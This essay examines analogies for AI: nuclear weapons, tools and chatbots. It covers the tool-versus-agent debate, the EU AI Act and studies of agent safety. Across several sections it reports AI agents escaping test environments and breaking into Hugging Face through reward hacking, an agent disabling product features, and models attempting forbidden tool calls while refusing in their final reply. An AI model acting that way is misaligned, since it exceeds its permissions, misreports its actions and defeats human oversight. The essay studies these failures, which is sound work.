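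### The fear that the air would catch fire

The Manhattan Project also offers a lesson for people who think the dangers of AI are exaggerated. In 1942 physicists considered whether an atomic explosion could start a nuclear reaction in the atmosphere that would keep itself going. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* tells how Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others took the possibility seriously and did the calculation. The reaction could spread only if

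energy released per second > energy lost per second.

They found that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions could release it, so the reactions would die out. The first test took place three years later.

The article recommends the same discipline for claims about AI. It is right that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. When human extinction is a possible outcome, almost any sacrifice to prevent it can look acceptable. Severity is still a good reason to investigate, and Bethe was asked to spend time on the question because the worst possible outcome was so severe.

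The article applies the lesson to a warning that Amodei gave in September 2026. He thought that large numbers of AI agents might seize control of much of the internet in as little as six to twelve months. They would do this with a botnet, a collection of compromised computers that all obey one controller, and it would be hard to get rid of. In its simplest form, this claim resembles the one about the atmosphere. If each compromised computer leads to b new ones a day and defenders recover a share c of them a day, the number N changes as

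dN/dt = (b − c)N,

and the botnet grows only if b is greater than c. Researchers could estimate both numbers on an isolated network, which would tell us more than another argument about whether Amodei sounds like Szilard.

The answer would be less final than Bethe's. The value of b depends on which model the agents use and how many computers have the same weakness, and c depends on how quickly defenders react. Both could change within weeks. Unlike nitrogen in the air, an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested, and later systems may be more capable. The test itself can also do harm if the network turns out not to be isolated.

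Nuclear scientists also got some calculations badly wrong. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo produced about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because a form of lithium that the designers thought would be mostly inert took part in the reaction. A calculation can justify dismissing a catastrophic hypothesis only if its assumptions are sound.

### The nuclear record and the argument of 2026

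By 2026 the Manhattan Project was being used as a slogan for AI development as well as a source of lessons. In 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". A piece in Mint objected that the two are "polar opposites", because the government started and ran the Manhattan Project and understood the science behind it, while private companies lead AI development and governments are trying to catch up.

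The slogan also suggests a race against a known enemy. A War on the Rocks essay recalls that Albert Einstein came to regret signing the 1939 letter, written by Szilard, that warned President Roosevelt that Germany might be building a bomb. Germany turned out to be nowhere near having one. Nobody in America could have known this in 1939, so the warning wasn't foolish, but it shows how a race can begin when one side can't see what the other is doing. The essay argues for giving the government time to deal with the threats from AI, which is roughly the opposite of what most people mean by a new Manhattan Project.

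A *Foreign Affairs* essay from September 2026, which the Azerbaijani site Minval published in Russian, questions whether nuclear governance has worked well enough to copy. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons within a decade, and today only nine do. The essay attributes much of this to causes other than the NPT and the IAEA's inspections, which usually get the credit. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under intense American pressure, Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive, and Israel bombed facilities in Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined enough to get the bomb anyway.

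The essay similarly argues that 81 years without a nuclear war are weak evidence that the system for preventing one works well. Hotlines and treaties helped, but so did luck, and there were several near misses. The essay also points out that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. The recent incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments did little damage and seem remote to most people, but the essay says that waiting for a worse incident would be too dangerous.

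Fujimoto and Benz, who defend the comparison, accept that arms control in its current form is unprepared for advanced AI, but still use nuclear weapons as their main reference point for military AI. They give three reasons: the stakes are comparable, the nuclear case offers the longest record of hostile superpowers agreeing on checks, and people in AI already have shared intuitions about deterrence. The second reason is strong, but the third calls for caution because a familiar comparison is easy to accept without checking it.

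*AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (Ferguson, 2026) calls for the kind of doctrine and arms control that Ferguson credits with stabilizing the Cold War. The near misses suggest the Cold War was less stable than that, although the superpowers might have had more of them without any agreements. People are also recommending arms control for AI while much of nuclear arms control is disappearing. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

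In their War on the Rocks essay *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. A country can require AI companies to contain their agents during tests without counting anyone's chips or persuading a rival to sign a treaty. They also call for stricter security in test environments. That proposal draws little on nuclear strategy, but it addresses the failure at Hugging Face more directly than deterrence or chip inspections would.

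## Tool and product: AI as something people use

People who call AI a tool usually mean that someone is in charge of it. The word implies that an AI system, like a hammer, does nothing without a user, has a known function, and causes harm only through misuse or malfunction.

Chatbots already fit the second assumption poorly, because the same chatbot can draft a will or explain a rash, but they still act only when a user prompts them. An agent needs only a first instruction and then continues on its own. Programmers who build agents now use "tool" for the things an agent works with, such as a web browser or a file editor, which makes the AI system the user of tools.

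Long before agents like these existed, people argued about whether advanced AI could remain a tool. Some of their predictions can now be checked.

### A program that shows its plan

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a research group that expected advanced AI to pursue goals and wanted to make those goals safe. He thought the group had overlooked a simpler possibility, that AI could be a tool people use. His main example, in the text reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the program has no goal that would lead it to trick her into accepting the first.

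Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with the same first step. Given some data D, each finds the action that scores highest on some measure P:

A* = the action A that maximizes P(A, D).

A tool then shows the user A*, its likely effects and other actions that scored well, while an agent carries out A*. *Tools versus agents*, a short restatement of the idea, gives the example of asking an AI to prevent human suffering. The AI's plans include killing everyone and curing all diseases, and a person reading the list would presumably see that only the second is acceptable.

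His argument has four premises:

1. Choosing an action and carrying it out are separate steps in nearly all software.
2. Programmers can therefore replace the instruction to act with an instruction to explain.
3. A program that only calculates and explains has no goal that deceiving its user would serve.
4. Most software already works this way, so people should expect advanced AI to work this way too.

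Some critics had told Karnofsky that a tool would need to act to collect data. He replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. He added that programmers might later let it skip some human checks on data collection, once those checks had proved unnecessary. That policy is sensible, but it would also make the tool more like an agent.

Others had told him that people would build agents anyway to get ahead of their rivals. He thought such people would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of shortsighted greed, and would probably ignore any theory of safe goals too. He favored security measures to stop them from launching unsafe agents.

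The first two premises have held up well, since a developer can still make an agent ask for approval before every action. Karnofsky was right that the separation is possible, but he overestimated how often people would want it.

### Whether a person can check the plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied the same year, mostly attacking the third premise. He argued that explaining a plan is also an action, and that a programmer has to specify what makes one explanation better than another. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the system answers that he will certainly die soon. If the patient despairs and ends his life, the forecast is accurate and the cure costs nothing. A program that scored its answers only on accuracy and cost might rate this one highly.

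He also doubted that people could check the plans. A chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an advanced system recommended a DNA sequence to produce a cure for cancer, its users might have no way to confirm that the resulting protein would fold as predicted. They could refuse the plan, but accepting it would mean trusting the system.

He answered the fourth premise by arguing that most software acts without a person's approval. A car adjusts its fuel mixture and stability control without first suggesting the changes to the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. People notice the programs that display suggestions because those are the ones they look at. This was his strongest objection, and it has held up best. Companies first released language models mainly as chatbots, which gave Karnofsky some support, but they soon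 started connecting them to other software.

The problem of checking an AI's output now also arises in more ordinary situations than Yudkowsky's examples. A programmer who asks an agent for a new feature may get back thousands of lines of code, and approving the code without reading it is not much different from letting the agent proceed without approval.

Karnofsky later changed his mind about part of this. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Open Philanthropy, September 2016), he wrote that he had once guessed that AI experts had good reasons for not worrying about the values of advanced AI, and had considered the difference between tools and agents a strong candidate. He no longer believed this after getting to know the field better. He had been wrong about why experts were calm, but that doesn't show that a tool would have been unsafe.

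### The cost of waiting for a person

Suppose Karnofsky was right and a tool would be safer. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that people would turn tools into agents regardless, because waiting for a human is expensive. The argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person's review takes up a share h of the total time, and the machine's part becomes k times faster, then

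overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k),

which can never exceed 1/h. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed. The better the program gets, the more its owner gains by removing the person.

Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later the players mainly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, players were increasingly losing because of their own mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mostly by preparing openings. Chess has clear rules and an undisputed winner, though, so it is much easier to show in chess than in a hospital that the human is making things worse.

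Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent. A program that can decide which data to collect will often learn faster than one that has to accept whatever it gets, just as researchers can save time by ending a clinical trial early when the answer is already clear. And since an agent can always choose to do nothing except answer questions, its options A include all the tool's options T. The best available result is therefore at least as good:

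max over T of V ≤ max over A of V.

Gwern calls this proof trivial and adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to refrain from acting. The proof also covers only V, which is whatever the system is maximizing. If V is a test score and the agent finds a way to read the answers, its larger set of options gives it a higher score and everyone else a worse result. The proof therefore supports the claim that agents will win on their own measure, but it gives no reason to think they will be safe.

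The essay also returns to Google Maps. Drivers follow its directions, so its answers change the traffic it is predicting. If everyone takes the route that looks fastest for them, all of their trips can take longer, an effect known as Braess's paradox. This can happen without misuse or malfunction, so the third assumption behind "tool" fails even for Karnofsky's own example.

Gwern's economic prediction was right about the direction of change. As mentioned earlier, some companies now leave most of their coding to agents, and many users seem to want more of this. In October, the software blogger Willison (2026) quoted the developer Ben Hylak as saying that every product he uses should feed into an agent, so that he never has to think about the products underneath.

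The same page also describes a failure, in which OpenAI's Astra model went through a company's whole product and "made the insecure things secure by turning them off". The instruction was presumably reasonable, and the agent did follow it in a sense. These anecdotes show that the demand exists, but they come from enthusiasts, who are not typical users, so they don't show how far it will spread. Gwern also conceded that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the change.

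### Many bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questioned whether anyone needed a single powerful system in the first place. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology then at Oxford, expected advanced AI to consist of a great many services, each with a limited task. His case has four main premises:

1. People value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no one service needs every ability.
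2. Other AI services can help to develop new ones, so the whole collection can become as capable as any general agent.
3. Developers can test the components separately, and can have some of them criticize or compete with others.
4. A general agent that rewrites itself would therefore be riskier without offering any compelling extra value.

Drexler thought researchers had treated AI too much like an animal, which has to survive and learn from its own experience. A translation program does neither, however good it gets. He wrote that efficient components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination".

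He counts an agent with a limited task as a service, so coding agents don't refute his view. But he sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, thinks general agents will probably be built unless someone actively prevents it, and worries about people who give an agent an open-ended goal such as making money.

Some of this looks prescient. In the January newsletter *My agents are working. Are yours?*, Clark (2026) credited Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first encounter powerful AI as many interacting services rather than one inscrutable agent. Judging by the newsletter's title, the services turned out to be agents too.

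The fourth premise is the weakest. Companies have found plenty of demand for agents that can do almost any task on a computer. Willison (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy bought a small computer to experiment with "Claws", which he described as a new layer on top of agents that handles jobs such as scheduling. Karpathy was a little suspicious of OpenClaw, one program of this kind, but loved the concept. Claws fit Drexler's prediction of software that coordinates other software, but they also look rather like the general agent that he thought nobody had much reason to build.

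In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that "agentic" systems carry out tasks rather than pursue goals of their own. He compares them to the institutions that build spacecraft, where one team proposes plans, managers choose among them, and others do limited jobs with a fixed budget. In his view, a limited task gives a system no reason to gather power.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also had a limited task, which was to do well in an evaluation, but that did not limit the means they used. Drexler lists this kind of behaviour, reward hacking, among the real risks and treats it as a problem of engineering and governance. That is a fair description, but it means the safety comes from the budget, the permissions and the managers, which are part of his design but which a company can leave out.

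### "Tool" as a recommendation

Narayanan and Kapoor's defence of "tool" survives much of this evidence. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI a tool that people "can and should remain in control of". This is partly a claim about what people should do, and examples of AI acting outside human control don't refute that part.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect that with advanced AI, more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI systems. People would decide what a system may do, watch it and correct it. They think this kind of control needs neither drastic laws nor technical breakthroughs. They also reject the idea that technology determines its own future, because it makes the choices of companies and governments look like events that nobody controls.

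The best reason to keep calling AI a tool is that it keeps people responsible for what the AI does. If a company's agent deletes a customer's files, the company would no doubt like to say that the agent decided to do it. Calling the agent a tool directs attention to whoever gave it permission to delete files, even when the agent chose every step itself.

But people can easily mistake the recommendation for a description. A manager who hears that AI is a tool may conclude that somebody already controls it, when the speaker only meant that somebody should. The claim that people can control AI is also a factual one, and whether it is true depends on the system and on what its developer has built around it. Gwern's argument applies here too. If control takes time, the firms that control their agents most carefully may lose customers to those that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor have good answers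 to this, such as liability for damage, but they only work if someone imposes them.

### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) accept that programs no longer have to be human-controlled tools with a specific function, but conclude that developers should stop short of full autonomy. All four worked at Hugging Face when they wrote the paper, the year before the break-in there.

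"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" defines an AI agent as software that can make plans suited to its context in an environment that is not fully predictable. It divides autonomy into five levels and describes what the user still controls at each.

| Level | What the model does | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Produces output that has no effect on what the program does next | Everything |
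| Router | Chooses between paths in the program | How each function works |
| Tool call | Chooses a function and the details to give it | Which functions run |
| Multi-step agent | Decides whether to continue and what to do next | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Writes new code and runs it | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, product marketing, surveys and news reports, and sorted the benefits and risks by the values they affect. Some risks come from the underlying model and are present at every level of autonomy, while others grow with autonomy. The risk of error grows because a mistake in one step can spoil the next. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and never corrects itself, it will complete 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

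Autonomy also brings benefits for some values. An agent could help a blind person find their way up a busy staircase, and would be less helpful if it had to keep asking permission. Mitchell and colleagues therefore favour semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, over a ban on all agents. They object to full autonomy because an agent with complete freedom to write and run code could override the people in charge of it.

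The argument does not depend on whether an agent has a mind, because a system without beliefs or desires can still run the wrong command. Mitchell and colleagues point out that philosophers usually explain an action by the beliefs and desires behind it, and that AI systems are not known to have either.

Their conclusion that risk rises with autonomy is plausible, but it rests on sorting claims rather than counting accidents. It is also unclear exactly where they draw the line. Under their table, an ordinary coding agent is fully autonomous because it writes and runs code. Their written definition is narrower and covers only systems that can do so "beyond predefined constraints", so a coding agent inside a well-sealed test environment would be acceptable.

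The narrower line, against fully autonomous systems, is more sensible, but a developer can cross it by accident. OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside a test, so they were nominally constrained. If an agent can find a way out, its developer may have built a fully autonomous system while believing it was semi-autonomous. Only a test can reveal the difference, and the test needs stronger constraints than the agent has.

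Mitchell and colleagues are therefore closer to Narayanan and Kapoor than their papers' titles suggest, since both want people to keep control. They disagree mainly about whether ordinary business practice will ensure this or whether developers need to rule out fully autonomous systems in advance. Events in 2026 supported Mitchell and colleagues' view of the danger, but have not shown that a rule against full autonomy could be enforced, and Gwern's argument gives reason to doubt that a voluntary rule would last.

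### Intended purpose in European law

Product-safety law contains a more careful version of the idea that a tool has a known function. The maker states what a product is for, and regulators judge its safety against that use. The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses this approach. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is usually the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name. The definition of intended purpose closely follows the one in the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices.

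The approach works well for a medical device, such as commercial software that examines photographs of adults' moles and helps dermatologists decide which ones to test for cancer.

1. The company writes down this purpose.
2. The purpose determines the risk class. Software that informs a diagnosis needs an outside body to check it, while an app that only stores the photographs may not count as a medical device at all.
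3. The purpose also determines the evidence. The company has to show that the software works for adults, but not for children.
4. Because the device needs an outside check, the AI Act as adopted also classes its AI as high-risk. This adds duties on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight.
5. A doctor who uses the software on a child has gone outside its purpose. If the company advertises it for children, the company has changed the purpose and needs new evidence.

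Each step relies on the software doing only one thing. Software that assesses moles can get one wrong, but it won't do anything outside that task, such as cancel the patient's next appointment.

A general agent gets its goal from the buyer after the sale, and then chooses its own means. The Act makes some allowance for this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", including misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. But this duty applies only to systems that are already high-risk, and for most systems that depends on the intended purpose. A provider can therefore often avoid the duty if it does not intend its system for a high-risk use.

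Another problem with treating AI as a product, according to the Institute for Law & AI's review of metaphors, is that harm to people's fundamental rights may not look like harm to a consumer. An agent may be unfair to someone who never bought it, used it or knew it existed.

### An office agent and a job vacancy

To see how this might work, imagine a company that sells an agent for "any office task". The owner of a small building firm in Lyon connects it to his email and tells it to clear the backlog. The backlog includes 80 applications for a bookkeeping job. The agent ranks them, invites five people to interview and sends the other 75 a polite rejection. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, a lawyer would have to go through roughly these steps:

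1. **Is it an AI system?** Yes. The definition covers systems with varying levels of autonomy that work out from their input how to produce outputs such as decisions.
2. **Is the practice banned?** Ranking applications is not. If the agent had also judged applicants' emotions from their faces in video interviews, it would probably have broken the ban on inferring emotions in the workplace, although nobody asked it to.
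3. **Is it high-risk?** The Act's list includes systems "intended to be used" for recruitment, such as filtering applications. If the advertisements show the agent hiring staff, it is on the list. If the instructions rule out hiring, it seems not to be. "Any office task" could support either answer.
4. **Who is the provider?** Someone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, including risk management and technical documentation. The builder could not possibly document a model he has never seen. The original company normally has to help him, but not if it clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.
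5. **Who oversees it?** A high-risk system needs a design that lets people understand, override and stop it, and its user has to assign someone competent to do so. Here that could be as simple as having the agent ask before it rejects anyone.

The fifth step would have solved the problem easily, but it applies only if someone has recognized at the third step that the agent does recruitment. The fourth step is hard to apply because it covers cases where a person changed the purpose, and the builder only wanted a tidy inbox. The purpose changed when the agent opened the first application and decided what to do with it.

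A court could deal with this by reading "any office task" literally, so that hiring counts as a use the provider intended. Most general agents would then be high-risk. Providers would have a good reason either to meet the duties or to block hiring in the software, and either would protect applicants better than a sentence in the instructions. This reading would also impose heavy duties on agents that people mostly use for minor tasks such as booking meeting rooms.

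### Rules for the model itself

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI almost entirely according to its intended purpose. Lawmakers later added rules for general-purpose AI models, which apply regardless of what a model is used for. Developers have to document the model and give companies that build on it the information they need to understand what it can and cannot do.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce serious risks from both development and use. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

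These rules close the most obvious gap, because they require someone to study what a model can do before anyone has decided what it is for. They also address part of the complaint that product law ignores the development stage. Their coverage of testing before release is less clear, since the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

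The rules also apply to the model, while much of what an agent can do depends on the software and permissions around it. A developer might thoroughly test a model's ability to attack computer networks without considering what it would do with access to a builder's inbox. Seventy-five mistaken rejections in Lyon are not a systemic risk to the European Union, so the applicants' protection would still depend on how someone interprets the words "any office task".

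## Chatbot: AI as a conversation

People who call an AI system a chatbot expect it to produce text, and they usually assume that somebody will read the text before anything happens, so the main danger is what the system says. This described conversational programs fairly well for more than 50 years, and many safety tests still rely on it. It fits agents badly because software may run their commands before anyone reads them.

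### From ELIZA to ChatGPT

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, often described as the first chatbot, at MIT in the 1960s. *ELIZA* (1966) explains that the program looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, split the sentence around it and rearranged the pieces. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could find "you" and "me", drop "It seems that", and put "hate" into a stock reply to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The same rule works for "love" or "owe" because the program doesn't use the word's meaning.

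ELIZA's best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, who can get away with appearing to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum wrote that the knowledge and reasoning users saw in their partner were "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

Weizenbaum may not have meant to build a chatbot. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that ELIZA was a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a machine types. He thinks its fame as a chatbot has obscured Weizenbaum's real interest, the users. The word "chatbot" did not exist until the mid-1990s, so people only began calling ELIZA one some 30 years after it was built. Figueroa-Torres (2024), in *The Three Social Dimensions of Chatbot Technology*, traces the word's popularity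 to Chatterbot, which Michael Mauldin created in 1994 to talk to players in a video game.

Chatbot technology changed a great deal after ELIZA. Cleverbot, launched in 2008, used pattern recognition to produce its replies, and in 2015 researchers trained a chatbot on film subtitles. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model, in November 2022. But in each case a person typed something, and the program replied and then waited. ELIZA could mislead or upset its user, but it could not act outside the conversation, for example by sending an email.

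### Two kinds of safety test

In a typical chat safety test, an evaluator sends the model a harmful request, such as a request for a stranger's medical details. The model answers or refuses, and a person or a second model labels the reply. The main result is

refusal rate = harmful requests refused / harmful requests sent.

A good test also includes harmless requests, to catch models that refuse too much. Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat. They measure something important when the reply is the model's only output, because a model that withholds dangerous instructions prevents the harm they would have done.

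An agent test needs more preparation. The evaluator sets a task and builds an environment, perhaps a copy of a hospital's records system filled with invented patients. The model gets tools for searching and changing the records, and software logs every action it requests. The evaluator scores the test mainly by checking the log for whether the agent opened a file without permission and whether it finished the job. The agent's final message is also evidence, but it may not match the log.

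### The same models with and without tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave five openly available models both kinds of test. The researchers wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, in sets of three with the same intent. In each set, one prompt was plain chat, one offered the model tools, and one offered tools and added pressure to misuse them. The researchers used twenty fixed rules to determine whether a tool call was unsafe, for instance because it asked for protected data or lacked a required authorization.

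Their main measure counts only the requests that a model had refused in chat:

divergence = refused requests that still led to an unsafe tool call / requests refused in chat.

This keeps a model from scoring badly just because it rarely refuses. Each model received 384 sets of harmful prompts. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of these requests in chat. When it had tools, it made unsafe calls for about 150 of those 289. The table gives the results without the added pressure.

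| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe calls, all harmful requests | Unsafe calls, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama look almost identical in the chat test, but Qwen made unsafe tool calls nearly twice as often. Command R seems the safest with tools, partly because it hardly used them. It called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

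The comparison is imperfect because the versions with tools also named the tools to use, so the wording changed along with the setting. The agents also had no memory or planning software, and their models were much smaller than the ones leading companies sell. The study shows that a chat score can be a poor guide to what a model does with tools, but its percentages probably don't apply to commercial agents.

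Gupta and colleagues also looked inside the models for a pattern of activity associated with refusal. In four of the five, the pattern was weaker when tools were available. A weaker pattern also predicted unsafe calls. Given one safe run and one unsafe run, the pattern's strength picked out the unsafe one 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. Restoring the pattern to its chat level prevented some unsafe calls, but mostly because the model stopped calling tools. The pattern might therefore be more useful for detecting unsafe calls than for preventing them.

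Larger commercial models show a related problem. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in 17,420 runs with simulated tools and planted personal data. It scored the model's words and actions in the same run, rather than comparing chat with tool use, and counted cases where the final reply refused a request after the model had already attempted a forbidden tool call.

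With ordinary instructions, this happened in 21% of GPT-5.2's runs on harmful requests and in 2% to 8% of the other models' runs. When the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorized, it still happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 runs, or about 5%. An evaluator who read only the last message would have counted all 219 as successes.

Some of these models may have looked at the data first and then decided not to share it. That is better than sharing it, but it is still a breach of privacy, as it would be if a nurse read a celebrity's file and told nobody. The rules also flagged 3.8% of runs on legitimate requests, so some of the calls counted as forbidden may have been false alarms. All six models now have successors, which could do better or worse.

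An earlier paper, *SafeArena* (2025), gave web agents 250 harmful tasks and found that safety training for conversation transferred poorly to the agents.

### Refusal and permission

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, call it a "category error" to carry refusal over from chatbots to agents. Harmful text, they argue, is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to recognize it. A command to delete user 7731 is different. It is routine if the customer has closed her account and a disaster if she hasn't, and the words of the command are the same in both cases. The harm depends on whether

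authority the action uses ⊆ authority the user granted,

which means that the agent does nothing beyond what the user has allowed.

The usual score can't detect this kind of failure. Suppose two agents receive the same harmless request to tidy a folder. One uses a tool that can reach only that folder, and the other uses one that can reach the whole account. Both get full marks because the request was harmless and they complied. Li and Zhao would instead score whether the agent did the task, stayed within its authority and resisted instructions planted by an outsider. They want separate software to check each action against a list of permissions before it runs.

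They go too far when they claim that training can't make a model's actions safe because the model never sees what the user has authorized. Developers can tell the model at least part of this. In *Mind the GAP*, an instruction to verify authorization raised the share of runs in which GPT-5.2 attempted no forbidden calls from 31% to 73%. It also helped the other five models, though many failures remained. Cartagena and Teixeira also tried software that blocked forbidden calls. The models kept attempting them at about the same rate, but less personal data reached their replies, which is a good argument for having the separate check as well.

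Refusal still has some value for agents. An agent asked to help harass a former partner should refuse, as a chatbot should, whatever permissions it has been given.

### What developers publish about agents

Few companies publish the kind of test that would reveal these problems. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information, up to the end of 2025, about 30 widely used agents. It found no internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Nine had published capability scores.

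These figures measure disclosure, since companies may well run tests they don't publish, and fewer than a quarter of those contacted responded. But companies build agents in a way that can easily leave the finished product untested. Most of the 30 agents run on a GPT, Claude or Gemini model. The model's developer tests the model, another company adds tools, and a customer decides what the agent may access, so each can reasonably point to the others' work instead of testing the whole agent.

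Official bodies have noticed the difference between chatbots and agents. In January 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, asked for public comment on how to secure AI agents and measure their security. It was concerned about systems whose actions affect the world outside the conversation, and especially about attackers hijacking them. The request suggests that the center did not yet have a settled way to test agents, though it made no finding to that effect.

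The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that agents pose greater risks because people have less opportunity to step in before a failure causes harm. It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. This gap affects chatbots too, so replacing chat tests with agent tests would only partly solve the problem.

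### Short conversations and long tasks

The chatbot category also affects how capable people think AI is. Most people judge a model by asking it something and reading the answer, which takes a minute or two. This can make the model look better than it is, since a model that describes a project fluently may lose track of it halfway through. It can also make the model look worse, since a model that gets a sum wrong in chat may get it right as an agent, where it can write and run a short program and try again if it fails.

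Shrager wrote in 2024 that once a conversation changes direction, large language models are essentially as lost as ELIZA. Whether or not this is true of conversation, the comparison did little to help readers predict that agents would soon complete software tasks that take skilled people hours.

METR, a non-profit organization that tests advanced AI systems, measures this with what it calls a time horizon. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs an agent on the same tasks. Longer tasks are usually harder, so METR fits a curve of the form

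P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person needs, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

For example, if an agent has a horizon of one hour and b is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 15 minutes (where t/h is ¼), 50% on one-hour tasks, and 20% on four-hour tasks. Someone who needs it to succeed 80% of the time should therefore think of it as a 15-minute agent. These times measure how long a person would take, and the agent itself might finish a one-hour task in ten minutes.

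*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimated a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon is the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, so METR needs enough tasks that the agent usually fails. If the agent completes most of the longest tasks, the same results could fit a horizon of 20 hours or 100 hours.

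The measure also relies on software tasks with a clear right answer, which are tidier than most jobs, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can replace an employee for two days. Nor does it measure whether an agent that can do a task will stay within its permissions. But a longer horizon gives users a reason to let an agent work alone for longer and leave more of its actions unread.

### Harm from the conversation itself

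In *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue that the conversational form itself causes problems. A search engine shows a page of competing sources, while a chatbot usually gives one confident answer and leaves out the alternatives. Users who rely on such answers may get less practice at weighing evidence.

Their argument about companionship is stronger. A chat has no natural end, and the chatbot is always available and nearly always agreeable. Someone who starts with homework can gradually start confiding in it about their mental health, without ever deciding to use it as a therapist. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which people with smaller social networks were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and more intensive use was associated with lower well-being. Unhappy people may use companions more, so this doesn't prove that chatbots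 cause the unhappiness. They also cite a study in which users of companions benefited from feeling that a person or an AI was paying attention to them.

If this gradual escalation is real, the standard chat test is inadequate even for chatbots, because it scores one reply at a time. A conversation can do harm over several months without containing any reply that an evaluator would mark as dangerous.

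Some of their other complaints have less to do with conversation. Data centres use water and electricity whether a model is used for chat or for editing files. Ghosh and colleagues accept that conversation helps some people with disabilities and language learners, and object mainly to making it the default for everything. They would prefer more specialized tools that run inside existing software, take defined inputs and produce results that people can check. Being able to check the results matters a great deal, because agents can also run inside existing software. Some of the business agents in the 2025 index start work when an email arrives, without any conversation.

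### Laws that define a chatbot

Lawmakers have mostly responded to the harm that companion chatbots may do to their users, which is also the subject of lawsuits such as *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, covers AI systems that converse in ordinary language, give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. Companies must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

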